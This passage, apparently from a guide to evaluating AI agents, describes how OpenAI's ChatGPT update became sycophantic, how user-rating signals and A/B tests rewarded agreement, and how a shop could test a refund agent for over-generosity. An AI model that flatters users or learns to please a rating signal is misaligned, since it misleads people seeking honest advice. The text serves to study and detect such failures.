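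The A/B test used the actual model and product with real users, so it was more realistic than any simulation. It still didn't reveal the sycophancy, because it mainly measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like being agreed with. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI thinks probably contributed to the sycophancy. If so, users' preference for agreement helped cause the failure and also made it look like an improvement. Similarly, customers would presumably give high ratings to a refund agent that approved every claim.

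OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for model behavior discouraged it. Its researchers were working on related problems, but their tests hadn't become part of the release process. OpenAI also says it hadn't focused enough on how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which made excessive agreement more dangerous.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good metrics and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over concerns that it can't measure precisely.

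A vague complaint from an experienced tester can be a reason to design a new test before release. If a tester at the shop finds the new refund agent "a bit too nice", they could give it 100 plainly invalid claims from friendly customers and count how many it approves. They could also run the same claims on the old agent to find out whether the new one is more generous.

The shop should also have people read randomly chosen chats without a list of failures to look for. An automated auditor can read far more chats, but people may notice things it has no instructions to report. If a problem affects 1% of chats, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example, though the reader still has to recognise it. Three hundred chats are far too few to reliably include a rare catastrophe, but a change in the agent's general manner would appear in many of them.
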